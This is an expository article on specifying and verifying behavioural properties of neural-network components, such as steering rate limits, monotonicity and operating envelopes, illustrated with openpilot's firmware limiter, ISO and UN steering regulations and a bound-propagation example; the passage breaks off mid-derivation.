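# Rate limits, monotonicity and operating envelopes as checkable properties of learned components

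## What a behavioural property is and how a learned component is held to it

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that a training program tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Engineers use such components in cars, aircraft and battery systems. They can rarely specify the right output for every input, but they can often name things that must never happen. A behavioural property is a statement of this kind. It makes a checkable claim, either true or false, about the inputs, outputs or motion of a component or system.

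A steering network from Nvidia shows the difficulty. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network to turn the image from one front-facing camera directly into a steering command, 1/R, where R is the turning radius in metres. The command is negative for left turns and positive for right turns, passing smoothly through zero when the car goes straight. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. The team had collected about 72 hours of driving. The only training signal was the human driver's steering, and training adjusted the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

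Nobody can write down the correct 1/R for every image such a camera might deliver. The recorded command is only one of many good answers, since another driver would have steered a little differently and still stayed on the road. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues point out in *CAMUS* that nobody can formally specify the distribution of possible inputs to a perception system either. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, a research agenda from 2020, recommends partial specifications that state necessary conditions for correctness. Every acceptable steering network meets such a condition, but so will some unacceptable ones.

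Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, give the basic definition. A property is a pair of sets, X for inputs and Y for outputs, and a network f satisfies it when

for all x in X: f(x) is in Y.

X is the input domain, the set of inputs over which the property is claimed. An x in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. A specification is a set of properties written in a form a tool can read. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and either proves the property for the whole domain, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

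The choice of X matters as much as the choice of Y. If X is every possible array of pixels, most of it is meaningless noise, on which a network may fail without harming a driver. If X is a small neighbourhood around a few hundred recorded images, the proof covers real roads but, as Boetius and Leue object, guarantees nothing for inputs far from those images.

### Four forms of property

Most requirements that engineers place on learned components in vehicles and batteries take one of four forms. In the formulas, u is a command, t is time and f is the network.

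A *fixed bound* keeps a command inside a range:

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

With limits of −0.2 and 0.2 per metre, the steering network would never command a turn tighter than a 5 m radius. It could still swing from full left to full right between two frames, and a *rate limit* rules that out:

|u(t + Δt) − u(t)| ≤ rΔt

Here r is the largest permitted change per second. Nvidia's system ran at 30 frames a second, so r = 0.3 would let the command change by at most 0.01 per metre between frames, and the swing from full left to full right would take 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds. Some authors limit the derivative instead. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) gives the example of a neural network flying a delivery drone among eight others, where each component of the drone's acceleration must stay below a_max. The derivative form is stricter, because a limit on samples does not constrain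 the signal between them.

*Monotonicity* means that an output never moves in the wrong direction as an input increases:

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A monotonicity property might require that a braking command not fall when the car's speed rises and everything else stays the same. The condition that everything else stays the same is easy to omit. When Boetius and Leue formalise monotonicity in input i, they compare pairs of input vectors and require only that input i be at least as large in one as in the other, leaving the remaining inputs free. Taken literally, this forces the network to ignore every input except i, because two vectors that agree in i and differ elsewhere qualify in both orders and so must have equal outputs. A verifier would then reject almost any useful network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports a view among researchers that specification is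 harder than verification, and slips like this one support it.

The last form is an *envelope* that a state must never leave:

always (v_min ≤ v ≤ v_max)

An aircraft's airspeed v, for instance, must stay between its lowest and highest safe values for the whole flight. This inequality has the same form as a fixed bound on a network's output, but v is a state of the plant, the physical system under control, and the network can influence it only through the plant's physics.

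The *operating envelope* of a system is the range of conditions and states, such as speed, temperature or road type, in which it is allowed to operate. Some of its limits are assumptions and others are requirements. Bojarski and colleagues trained their lane-following network only on stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, so any requirement on the network should assume that the car is following a lane. A speed range can be both an assumption about the car's initial speed and a requirement on its speed afterwards.

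"Always" comes from temporal logic, the branch of logic for statements about how things change over time. It is usually written G, for "globally", and Gφ is true of a course of events if φ holds at every moment. *ROVER* (2025) checks a driving policy in the video game Mario Kart against rules in signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities. It writes the speed limit as G_[0,∞](speed < 90), where the subscript gives the time window. A companion operator, F, means "eventually" and can express a rule that allows recovery, such as that whenever the car is off the track, it must be back on it within 60 time steps. A recording of one drive can refute an "always" statement, because a single violation is enough, but it cannot establish the statement for unrecorded drives.

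### One run of the network or two

A single run of the network can show that it violates a fixed bound, but showing that it violates monotonicity takes two. For example, a braking command of 0.4 is a violation only when compared with a higher command at a lower speed. A property that relates several runs is called a hyperproperty. Seshia and colleagues class monotonicity as a "two-safety" property, meaning that a pair of runs suffices as a counterexample, and note that such properties are in theory not much harder to verify or test than ordinary safety properties.

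Rate limits and monotonicity both compare two outputs. For a rate limit, the outputs come from consecutive frames of the same drive, so an engineer can find every violation in an ordinary log. The log may be useless for checking monotonicity, because the two situations to compare (the same road and gap, at a higher speed) may never have occurred in one drive, or at all.

The Nvidia network has no memory and computes each command from a single image. A rate limit therefore turns into a claim about every pair of images that could follow each other within Δt, and someone has to say which pairs those are. Stability offers a way around this. It is the property that a small change of input produces at most a stated change of output, and its most common form is Lipschitz continuity:

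|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

The double bars denote the distance between two inputs, and K is a constant. If the input changes by at most s per second, it changes by at most sΔt between two samples. The output then changes by at most KsΔt, so the rate limit holds whenever Ks ≤ r. This argument can work for a network that reads a temperature or a battery current, where s may be small and known, but it is nearly useless for a camera, because the shadow of a bridge changes thousands of pixels at once, which makes s very large.

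### The network alone and the network in the loop

A component property concerns the network's inputs and outputs and needs no model of the plant. A closed-loop property concerns the network and the plant acting on each other over time. For example, the network's command moves the car, which changes the next image and therefore the next command. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, distinguish the two by their specifications, which concern the network's outputs when the network is checked alone and the plant's states when the whole system is checked. Bojarski and colleagues used a closed-loop criterion when they tested their network in simulation. They counted an intervention each time the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, a distance that is not one of the network's outputs.

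In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop verification. The plant is modelled as a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u), where x is now the plant's state, f its physics and u the network's command. One of the twelve test problems is a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 s it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and it outputs an acceleration command. When the lead car suddenly slows with a command of −2, the distance must stay at or above 10 + 1.4v for the next 5 s, where v is the following car's speed.

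A controller that always outputs zero satisfies any fixed bound that includes zero, any rate limit, and monotonicity in every input. It also passes the closed-loop test. From the benchmark's worst starting position (a gap of 79 m, the lead car at 32 m/s and the follower at 30.2 m/s), the equations of motion without air drag give a gap of about 67 m after 5 s, against a required 52 m. The controller would break the distance rule after about 6.7 s. A 5 s guarantee for the trained network therefore does not by itself show that the network brakes for the car in front. An engineer who wants that assurance would need to ask for a longer window or a harder scenario.

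Longer windows take more computation to check, and unlimited ones may be impossible. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues note in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* that verification against standard temporal logics is often undecidable for such systems (no program can settle every case), so tools usually check a bounded number of steps.

Component properties alone do not guarantee closed-loop safety. In a study of TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that the aircraft can leave the taxiway even though the network's outputs are normalised into the safe range. An estimate within that range can still be wrong. Closed-loop proofs are also limited, because they hold for the equations in the model, and a real car on a wet road may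 behave differently.

### Three ways to secure a property

One can prove the property of the trained network, build it into the network's architecture, or enforce it from outside while the system runs.

Kouvaros and colleagues used formal proof to check two networks from Boeing. One estimates the probability that an aircraft about to land will collide with another vehicle, and the system rejects the landing when the estimate exceeds 0.75. For 50 situations without a collision, their verifier proved that the estimate stays at or below 0.75 even if every input shifts by up to 1.5. For 50 situations that ended in a collision, it proved that the estimate stays at or above 0.75 in 45 cases and found counterexamples in the other five. Each answer took less than a second. The authors suspect that some of the shifts turned a collision into a near miss, in which case the network's changed answer was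 correct and the property should have allowed it. The other network, an image classifier with roughly 100,000 neurons, was much harder to check. At the largest perturbation they tried, the verifier found counterexamples for 10 of 20 images and reached the two-hour time limit on each of the other 10.

Building a property into the network's structure avoids the search. The landing network ends in a sigmoid, a function whose values lie between 0 and 1, so its output is always a valid probability. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks, a weight on a rotating arm steadies a cart on a spring. Two of the controllers end in a tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies their output by 11, so their commands satisfy −11 ≤ u ≤ 11 whatever parameters training produces. Monotonicity can be built in similarly. If all the weights are non-negative and every activation function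 is non-decreasing, no output can fall when an input rises. However, the network cannot represent functions outside this restricted class, so it cannot learn the true relation if that relation is not monotone.

A limiter is conventional code between the network and the actuator that blocks or clips commands outside set bounds. For the rate limit above, it stores the last command it sent and allows the next one to differ by at most 0.01. If the last command was 0.05 and the network outputs 0.20, the limiter sends 0.06. The guarantee depends on a few lines of ordinary code, which a reviewer can read, and it still holds after any retraining of the network. But the limiter does not improve the network, and it may clip a command that the car needs in an emergency. It also cannot secure monotonicity in an input, because that requires comparing two runs of the network and the limiter has only the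 one that occurred.

Closed-loop properties need a more elaborate guard, because clipping a command does not by itself keep a state in range. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) describes one for a drone that must keep out of no-fly zones. The monitor predicts where the learned controller will take the drone and switches to a safe controller when the prediction leaves the safe region. The guard's reliability depends on how accurate the prediction is and on whether the switch comes early enough for the safe controller to recover.

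### From a property to a solver query

To show that f(x) is in Y for every x in X, a verifier looks for a violation, which is an x in X with f(x) outside Y. If no such x exists, the property holds. In logic, a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of values makes the negation true.

A toy network with two inputs shows both possible answers. Let x₀ be a car's speed and x₁ the nearness of an obstacle, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden neurons and one output, the braking command u, with negative values for acceleration:

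h₁ = max(0, x₀ + x₁)

h₂ = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

u = h₁ − 2h₂

Take the fixed bound u ≤ 2 first. The network goes into a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained networks. The negated property goes into a separate file in VNN-LIB, the query language that most verifiers read. After a line with the version number, the query in the syntax of VNN-LIB 2.0 is:

```
(declare-network brake
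  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 2.0))
```

X[0,0] is the speed, X[0,1] the nearness and Y[0,0] the braking command. The first four assertions describe the input domain and the last one describes a violation. The answer is "unsatisfiable", which a person can check by hand here. h₁ is at most 2 because each input is at most 1, and h₂ is never negative, so u cannot exceed 2. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, and verifiers for real networks automate this kind of reasoning by computing bounds on the neurons layer by layer. The last assertion needs a strict inequality because with ">=" the solver would return speed 1 and nearness 1, where u is exactly 2, as a violation even though the property holds.

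For monotonicity in speed the query needs the network twice. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, provide a declaration for this, "equal-to", which introduces a second copy of a network with its own inputs and outputs:

```
(declare-network brake_copy
  (equal-to brake)
  (declare-input  W float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))
```

This declaration follows the first one, and the assertions come after both. They give W the same domain as X, set X[0,0] ≤ W[0,0] (the copy's speed is at least as high) and X[0,1] = W[0,1] (the obstacle is equally near), and describe the violation as Y[0,0] > V[0,0], less braking at the higher speed. The solver now finds a solution with nearness 0.5, where the command is 1 at speed 0.5 and 0.5 at speed 1, so the network brakes half as hard at twice the speed. The proof of u ≤ 2 did not reveal this violation.

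Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output, so engineers who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies of the network into one larger ONNX file. In Boetius and Leue's method, for example, a small hand-built network generates the pair of inputs, two copies of the network under test process them, and another small network checks the pair of outputs. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is no longer the file that runs in the product. Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that every benchmark in the main track of that year's contest had a version in the new language. The contest awards ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and none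 for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

A property proved with a very small margin can still fail on the device, because computers round numbers while many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact. In the 2026 contest, the organisers reran each proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the standard ONNX software. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed it kept its points, but the result could not count against another tool's proof. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly tighter limit than the vehicle needs, with a margin larger than the rounding error.

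### In what sense a property explains a network

Researchers have also tried to explain how the Nvidia network arrives at a steering command. According to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019), they looked for the elements of the road image that most influence the steering decision. Such explanations are hard to complete. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) notes that the network has no hard boundary between the parts that extract features from the image and the parts that steer.

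A behavioural property explains a component in a different sense. Someone who knows that the command changes by at most 0.01 per frame can predict something about every future drive, plan for it, and recognise a fault when the wheel moves faster, but does not learn which pixels mattered or why the car turned. The toy network allows both kinds of explanation. The monotonicity query shows that braking can weaken as speed rises, and the formula shows that the cause is the term −2h₂, which takes effect when x₀ exceeds x₁. In a network with 250,000 parameters, an engineer may still be able to answer the query, but can no longer find the cause by reading the formula.

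## Steering rate limits enforced outside the network: openpilot

openpilot is driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, and it runs on a small computer that owners add to an ordinary production car. A neural network on this computer processes camera images 20 times a second and outputs the path the car should take. The resulting steering commands then pass through separate firmware, which enforces a rate limit.

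In earlier versions, the network predicted the path a human driver would take, and a hand-written optimiser worked out how to reach that path from the car's current position. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, comma.ai removed the last of this optimiser from steering. The network now learns the whole manoeuvre from a second learned model, which is given the rest of the recorded drive during training. No hand-written planner remains to smooth out a bad steering decision, so the firmware now matters more.

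### The two requirements and the claim about the network

In its *Safety* documentation, comma.ai states two main requirements for openpilot. The driver must always be able to retake manual control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the vehicle "must not alter its trajectory too quickly for the driver to safely react".

The firmware that enforces both requirements runs on the panda, a microcontroller between openpilot's computer and the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. For the first requirement, the panda keeps a yes-or-no variable named controls_allowed, which becomes yes when the driver switches on cruise control and no when the driver brakes or cancels. While it is no, the panda blocks all control commands to the car. The requirement is therefore an "always" property: whenever the driver brakes, no steering command goes through until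 the driver engages the system again.

The second requirement cannot yet be checked because it gives no number for "too quickly". In 2018 comma.ai gave a more precise version to volunteers who adapt openpilot to new cars. The driver must have at least one second before the car deviates significantly from its path, either after a completely wrong steering command or when steering torque suddenly disappears in a bend. The driver must also be able to override the system with less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque at the wheel, which is a light pull.

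comma.ai concludes in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network", and invites users to modify the network as they like. The claim is sound if one reads "functional safety" as engineers do. In ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on the subject, the term means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. The firmware's rate limit would hold even if a random number generator issued the commands. comma.ai accordingly treats a wrong path from the network as poor quality and not as a safety failure, on the grounds that the driver is watching and can correct it. A passenger would probably use the word "safety" more broadly, and the company itself adds that safety overall is "holistic".

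The guarantee depends on the firmware being correct. The README of *opendbc*, comma.ai's library of car interfaces, lists the safeguards. The panda starts in a silent mode in which it sends nothing. Unit tests exercise the safety logic for each supported car variant and must together execute every line of it. A static analyser looks for violations of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-relevant software, and a mutation test plants faults to see whether the analyser catches them. These checks do not prove the firmware correct. Full line coverage shows only that each line ran at least once, so the code could still misbehave for some combinations of speed, last command and new command.

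Since openpilot is open source, anyone can publish a modified version. comma.ai requires anyone who changes the safety code to keep the full test suite passing and to stop using the openpilot name. It bans those who do not comply, and their users, from its servers.

### From a command to the steering motor

The Toyota RAV4 of 2023 and 2024 accepts a target angle for the steering wheel, which makes its limiter easy to follow. A new command θ_new arrives 50 times a second. The limiter compares it with the previous command θ_last and requires

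|θ_new − θ_last| ≤ d(v)

where the allowance d depends on the car's speed v. openpilot's code for this interface gave the following values before a redesign that comma.ai announced in 2025:

| Speed | Turning further from centre | Returning towards centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s or less | 0.30° per command (15° per second) | 0.36° per command (18° per second) |
| 15 m/s | 0.225° (11.25° per second) | 0.31° (15.5° per second) |
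| 25 m/s or more | 0.15° (7.5° per second) | 0.26° (13° per second) |

The code contains only the first and last rows and interpolates between them. The limits allow the wheel to turn faster toward centre than away from it, since straightening the wheel usually undoes a mistake.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, the last command was 2.00° and the network outputs 5.00°. Each command can differ from the last by at most 0.15°, so the next can be at most 2.15°, and reaching 5.00° takes 20 commands, or 0.4 s. openpilot's main computer clips the network's output to 2.15° before sending it. The panda then checks the message and blocks it if it exceeds the limit. In normal driving the panda blocks nothing, so a blocked message indicates that something upstream has failed.

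When a command would steer the car in the wrong direction, clipping it still turns the wheel that way, only more slowly, while blocking it adds no steering at all. Blocking is better on a straight road but may be worse in a bend.

The allowance has to fall with speed because the same wheel movement has a much larger effect on a fast car. A car on a curve of radius R accelerates sideways at v²/R. For small angles, 1/R is roughly θ/(iL), where θ is the steering-wheel angle in radians, i the steering ratio (how many degrees the steering wheel turns for one degree at the road wheels) and L the distance between the axles. Lateral jerk, the rate at which the sideways acceleration changes, is then about

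j = v² × (rate of change of θ) / (iL)

The previous section used a rate limit of 0.3 per metre per second for the Nvidia network, which is only 0.01 per frame. At 30 m/s, that limit would permit a jerk of 0.3 × 30² = 270 m/s³, more than fifty times what the international standards recommend.

For the Toyota, with i = 13.7 and L = 2.8 m, 7.5° per second at 75 mph (33.5 m/s) gives about 3.8 m/s³. A comment in the code gives about 2.0 m/s³. The difference is probably due to understeer, the tendency of a fast car to turn less sharply than its wheels are angled, which is not included in the simple formula.

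By the same formula, the table's limit of 15° per second at 5 m/s corresponds to a jerk of 0.17 m/s³, while its limit of 7.5° per second at 25 m/s corresponds to 2.1 m/s³. The table therefore restricted the jerk that occupants feel more than ten times as strictly at the lower speed, and could stop the car from taking a tight, slow corner that posed little danger. In June 2025, with *openpilot 0.9.9*, comma.ai introduced a limiter with the same maximum lateral acceleration and jerk at every speed. It went first into the newly supported Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, and the company said that the RAV4, Fords and Nissans would follow soon.

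The redesign also adds a fixed bound, which is needed because a rate limit alone lets a command keep growing. Under a limit of 2.0 m/s³, a command that grows at the maximum rate reaches a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² after 1.5 s and 6 m/s² after 3 s without ever violating the limit.

Many cars accept a steering torque instead of an angle. On one setting for Toyotas, the torque command has a maximum of 1,500 units and may rise by 15 units a hundred times a second, so full torque takes at least 1 s to build up. The command may fall by 25 units at a time, so full torque can drop to zero in 0.6 s. According to a comment in the code, steps of 45 or more make the RAV4's steering unit report a fault, so some of these limits reflect the hardware's tolerance as well as the driver's. A torque limit determines the car's motion less directly than an angle limit, because the same torque turns the wheel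 by different amounts at different speeds and on different surfaces.

The carmaker's power steering has its own limiter beneath these checks. openpilot steers through the messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, and the steering unit restricts how much those messages can do. comma.ai's engineers once got around this limit by using a Prius's self-parking mode at speed on a closed airstrip. Self-parking needs high torque because a stationary wheel is hard to turn, and the steering unit decides how much torque to allow based on the speed reported to it. When the unit received a false low speed, the car swerved so violently that the engineers thought it would flip.

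### Where the 0.9 seconds come from

comma.ai gives one number for how long the driver has. According to a footnote in *Safety*, the actuator limits follow ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, and the lateral limits there translate to 0.9 s of maximum actuation for a deviation of 1 m. The footnote does not include the calculation, but the standard's figures are enough to reconstruct it.

ISO 11270 is the standard for lane keeping assistance, published as ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014). It requires systems to work at least between 20 and 30 m/s. The lateral acceleration that the system causes "shall not exceed" 3 m/s², and the average lateral jerk over any half second "should" stay within 5 m/s³. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a system can exceed the jerk limit and still conform.

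Suppose a car is driving straight along the centre of its lane when the system starts to steer it sideways as hard as the limits allow.

With the acceleration limit alone, the acceleration can jump to 3 m/s² instantly. The sideways distance after t seconds is ½ × 3 × t², which reaches 1 m at t = √(2/3) = 0.82 s.

If the jerk may never exceed 5 m/s³ at any instant, the acceleration takes 0.6 s to reach 3 m/s². During that time the car moves 5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 m and reaches a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. The remaining 0.82 m takes another 0.50 s, for a total of 1.10 s.

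The standard's actual wording falls between these cases. An average jerk of 5 m/s³ over half a second means that the acceleration may rise by at most 2.5 m/s² in any half second, however abruptly. In the worst permitted case, the acceleration jumps to 2.5 m/s² at the start and to 3 m/s² half a second later. The car moves 0.31 m in the first half second and the remaining 0.69 m in another 0.38 s, for a total of 0.88 s.

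| Limits applied | Time to drift 1 m |
|---|---|
| Acceleration 3 m/s² only | 0.82 s |
| Acceleration, and half-second average jerk 5 m/s³ | 0.88 s |
| Acceleration, and jerk 5 m/s³ at every instant | 1.10 s |

The middle figure rounds to 0.9 s, so comma.ai probably used the averaged limit. That is slightly less than the one second the company asked for in 2018. The averaged jerk limit gives the driver only 0.06 s more, compared with 0.28 s for the strict form. A real steering motor cannot jump instantly, so the true time would be somewhat longer.

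The old Toyota table was stricter than the standard. At a constant jerk of 2.0 m/s³, the car drifts 2.0 × t³ / 6 metres in t seconds, so it takes 1.44 s to drift 1 m. Another comment in the code covers the case where the low-speed allowance of 15° per second applies at 75 mph. The jerk is then about 4.0 m/s³, and the driver still has about 1.1 s before the car drifts 1 m.

Whether 0.9 s is enough depends on the driver and the lane. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 0.95 m on each side, so a 1 m drift puts its wheels just over the line. By then it is moving sideways at about 2.4 m/s, and a driver who steers back at 3 m/s² needs almost another metre to stop the sideways movement. Under the averaged limit, the car drifts 1.3 m if the driver responds after 1.0 s, and 3.1 m, most of a lane, if the driver responds after 1.5 s.

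comma.ai has also borrowed these numbers from a standard for a different kind of system. The 2014 text covers systems that help a driver stay in the lane. ISO is now revising it, and the new scope excludes systems that reduce the driver's steering work by steering continuously, as openpilot does.

### The limits in UN regulations

Three United Nations regulations cover steering by such systems in the countries that apply them, and two contain almost the same numbers as ISO 11270.

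Regulation 79, on steering equipment, covers lane keeping that the driver switches on. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) gives the regulation's cap on the lateral acceleration of such systems as 3 m/s². Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* lists the regulation's jerk limit as 0.5 g per second, which is 4.9 m/s³. In January 2026 the regulation had two current versions and a third in preparation. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a British proposal from that month to clarify the boundary between Regulation 79 and Regulation 171.

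Regulation 171 covers newer assistance systems that steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. Its original text, published in the EU as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect in September 2024. For cars and vans, the manufacturer specifies the maximum lateral acceleration at which the system keeps the vehicle in its lane, up to a limit of 3 m/s². For buses and lorries the limit is 2.5 m/s². The half-second average of lateral jerk "shall not exceed" 5 m/s³, so ISO's recommendation is a requirement here. During a lane change, the system must be designed to add no more than 1.5 m/s² to the lateral acceleration from the bend and to keep the total within 3.5 m/s².

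The regulation also requires something closer to comma.ai's second requirement, that the system's actions remain controllable for the driver given the driver's likely reaction time. It lists limiting the steering output as one method. The regulation gives no reaction time in seconds, so the manufacturer has to justify one to the approval authority. The effort needed to override the steering may not exceed 50 newtons.

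In 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles reviewed a second series of amendments to Regulation 171. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the responsible task force said that each series adds new uses rather than fixing safety deficiencies in the previous one.

Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping, in which the system drives and the person need not supervise. The original text, as reproduced by MarkLines, restricts it to speeds up to 60 km/h and to roads with a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. A later amendment raised the top speed to 130 km/h. The regulation's basic lane-keeping rule is an envelope that requires the car to stay inside its lane. Limits meant to give a supervising driver time to react are less useful here because the driver need not supervise.

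### A bend that tightens

A limit on lateral acceleration can conflict with the requirement to stay in the lane. To follow a bend of radius R at speed v, a car needs a lateral acceleration of v²/R. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the limit of 3 m/s², the tightest bend it can follow has a radius of 300 m. If the bend tightens to 250 m, the car needs 3.6 m/s², but a correctly working limiter still permits only 3 m/s². The shortfall of 0.6 m/s² carries the car 1 m towards the outside of the bend in 1.8 s.

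Manufacturers and governments argued about this case for more than a year. In November 2019 the electric-vehicle association AVERE proposed raising the limit in Regulation 79 to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h, provided there was no heavy rain and the air was warmer than 4 °C (GlobalAutoRegs). In February 2020 the United Kingdom proposed a narrower exception that would let a lane-keeping system exceed the limit where the car could not otherwise stay in its lane, for example on a tightening curve (GlobalAutoRegs).

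The European Commission, South Korea and the carmakers' association OICA supported the change. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway expressed concerns. The Dutch expert argued that the problem one manufacturer had reported came from its own design choices, not from the regulation.

By September 2020 the proposal had become more specific. In the version on GlobalAutoRegs, a car could exceed 3 m/s² by up to 40%, or 4.2 m/s², for at most two seconds. At 30 m/s this would have covered bends with a radius as small as 214 m. Supporters wanted to avoid behaviour that might surprise the driver and the traffic behind. The Netherlands objected that the exception could confuse drivers about what the system was doing and lead them to rely on it too much. The working party put the proposal on hold, and AVERE's text was later withdrawn, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

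Physics supports the Dutch argument about design choices, at least when the system can see the bend. At 27.4 m/s, the car could follow the 250 m radius with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s², it would need about 38 m to slow to that speed from 30 m/s, so a system that detects the tightening that far ahead can satisfy both requirements. If it detects the tightening later, it must break one of them, and the British position is then more attractive because briefly reaching 3.6 m/s² on a dry road is less dangerous than leaving the lane.

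UNECE's Regulation 171 later included parts of both positions. It requires systems to be able to adapt their speed to road curvature. It also permits more than 3 m/s² in cars and vans under four conditions: the display informs the driver of the situation, no warning about inattention is active, the car remains controllable, and it does not exceed the speed limit the system has determined. Unlike the failed proposals, it does not specify by how much or for how long the car may exceed 3 m/s².

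### What the limits let through

The limits only guard against a sudden swerve that the driver cannot correct in time. A car can stay well within them and still drift off the road. A steering error that produces a constant lateral acceleration of 0.05 m/s², a sixtieth of the limit, moves the car 1 m sideways in 6.3 s. An attentive driver has plenty of time to correct this drift, but it is easier to miss than a sudden swerve.

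A controller that always outputs zero also satisfies these limits. If a car enters a bend of 600 m radius at 30 m/s with its wheels straight, it is 1 m off its path after 1.15 s. In a bend of 300 m radius, this takes 0.82 s, less than the 0.9 s that the limits give the driver after the worst permitted swerve. Real roads usually tighten gradually, which adds some time, unless the system stops steering in the middle of a bend.

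This is hard to reconcile with the principle in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system the driver supervises. The principle keeps the firmware simple, because the panda can respond to any fault by blocking messages, and it is reasonable if the driver's hands are already on the wheel. But comma.ai itself acknowledged that doing nothing can be dangerous with its 2018 requirement of one second after a loss of steering torque, and regulators have taken the same view. ISO requires lane keeping to fade out smoothly when it switches to stand-by. UNECE requires systems that reach their limits to avoid a sudden loss of steering support and to continue helping as far as possible. A limiter that only inspects outgoing commands cannot enforce this, because it can block a bad command but cannot generate a good one to replace it.

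The argument for 0.9 s also depends on the driver looking at the road. openpilot monitors the driver with a camera and warns when it detects distraction, but monitoring works more slowly than steering. Regulation 171, for example, allows a system to wait until the driver has looked away for five seconds before it gives a warning. If the driver looks back 1.5 s after a swerve begins, the car is already 3.1 m off course, well before such a warning is due.

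The limiter depends on accurate measurements. The allowance depends on speed, so a speed reading that is too low permits too much steering. An angle limiter also needs the measured position of the wheel when the driver engages the system, because the first command has no earlier command to compare it with. The angle sensor whose readings travel over the CAN bus was not built for safety-critical use, and it can glitch or fail. A limiter inside the power steering can avoid relying on this sensor by calculating the rate from how the power steering drives its motor.

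In simulation, researchers have produced hazards using steering and speed commands that never exceeded openpilot's limits. Ruling out such cases requires a closed-loop property, one about where the car ends up on the road.

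## A proved limit on how far a steering network can drift: the CARLA study

A steering error can be small enough to pass every limiter and still take a car out of its lane. To rule out such errors, an engineer has to examine the network itself. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) did this for four small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They calculated how far fog, darkness or a low sun could push each network's steering from its clear-weather value, and compared the results with drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their method, bound propagation, can be explained with a network of two neurons.

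### Bound propagation on two neurons

Let the steering command be

u = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, y), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Up to x = 1 the second term is zero and u = 2x. Beyond that, u = x + 1, so the command runs from 0 to 3. Nobody can write out the cases like this for thousands of neurons, so a verifier computes a range that is certain to contain every output.

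The simplest way to bound the output is to pass a lowest and a highest value through each operation. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2], so the first term lies in [0, 4]. ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives [−1, 4], which is correct but too wide, because the method ignores that both terms share the same x. An output of 4 would need x = 2 in the first term and x ≤ 1 in the second. An engineer who needs u ≤ 3.5 cannot prove it from this bound. Cutting the input range in two at x = 1 doesn't help, because the upper piece still gives 4. Cutting it into four equal pieces lowers the bound to 3.5, which is just enough.

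Linear bounds keep track of x. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, the method that Ghalan and colleagues use. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the neuron's input y runs from a negative value l to a positive value h. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and h. The lower line is y itself if h is at least as large as |l|, and zero otherwise. For the second neuron, y = x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so

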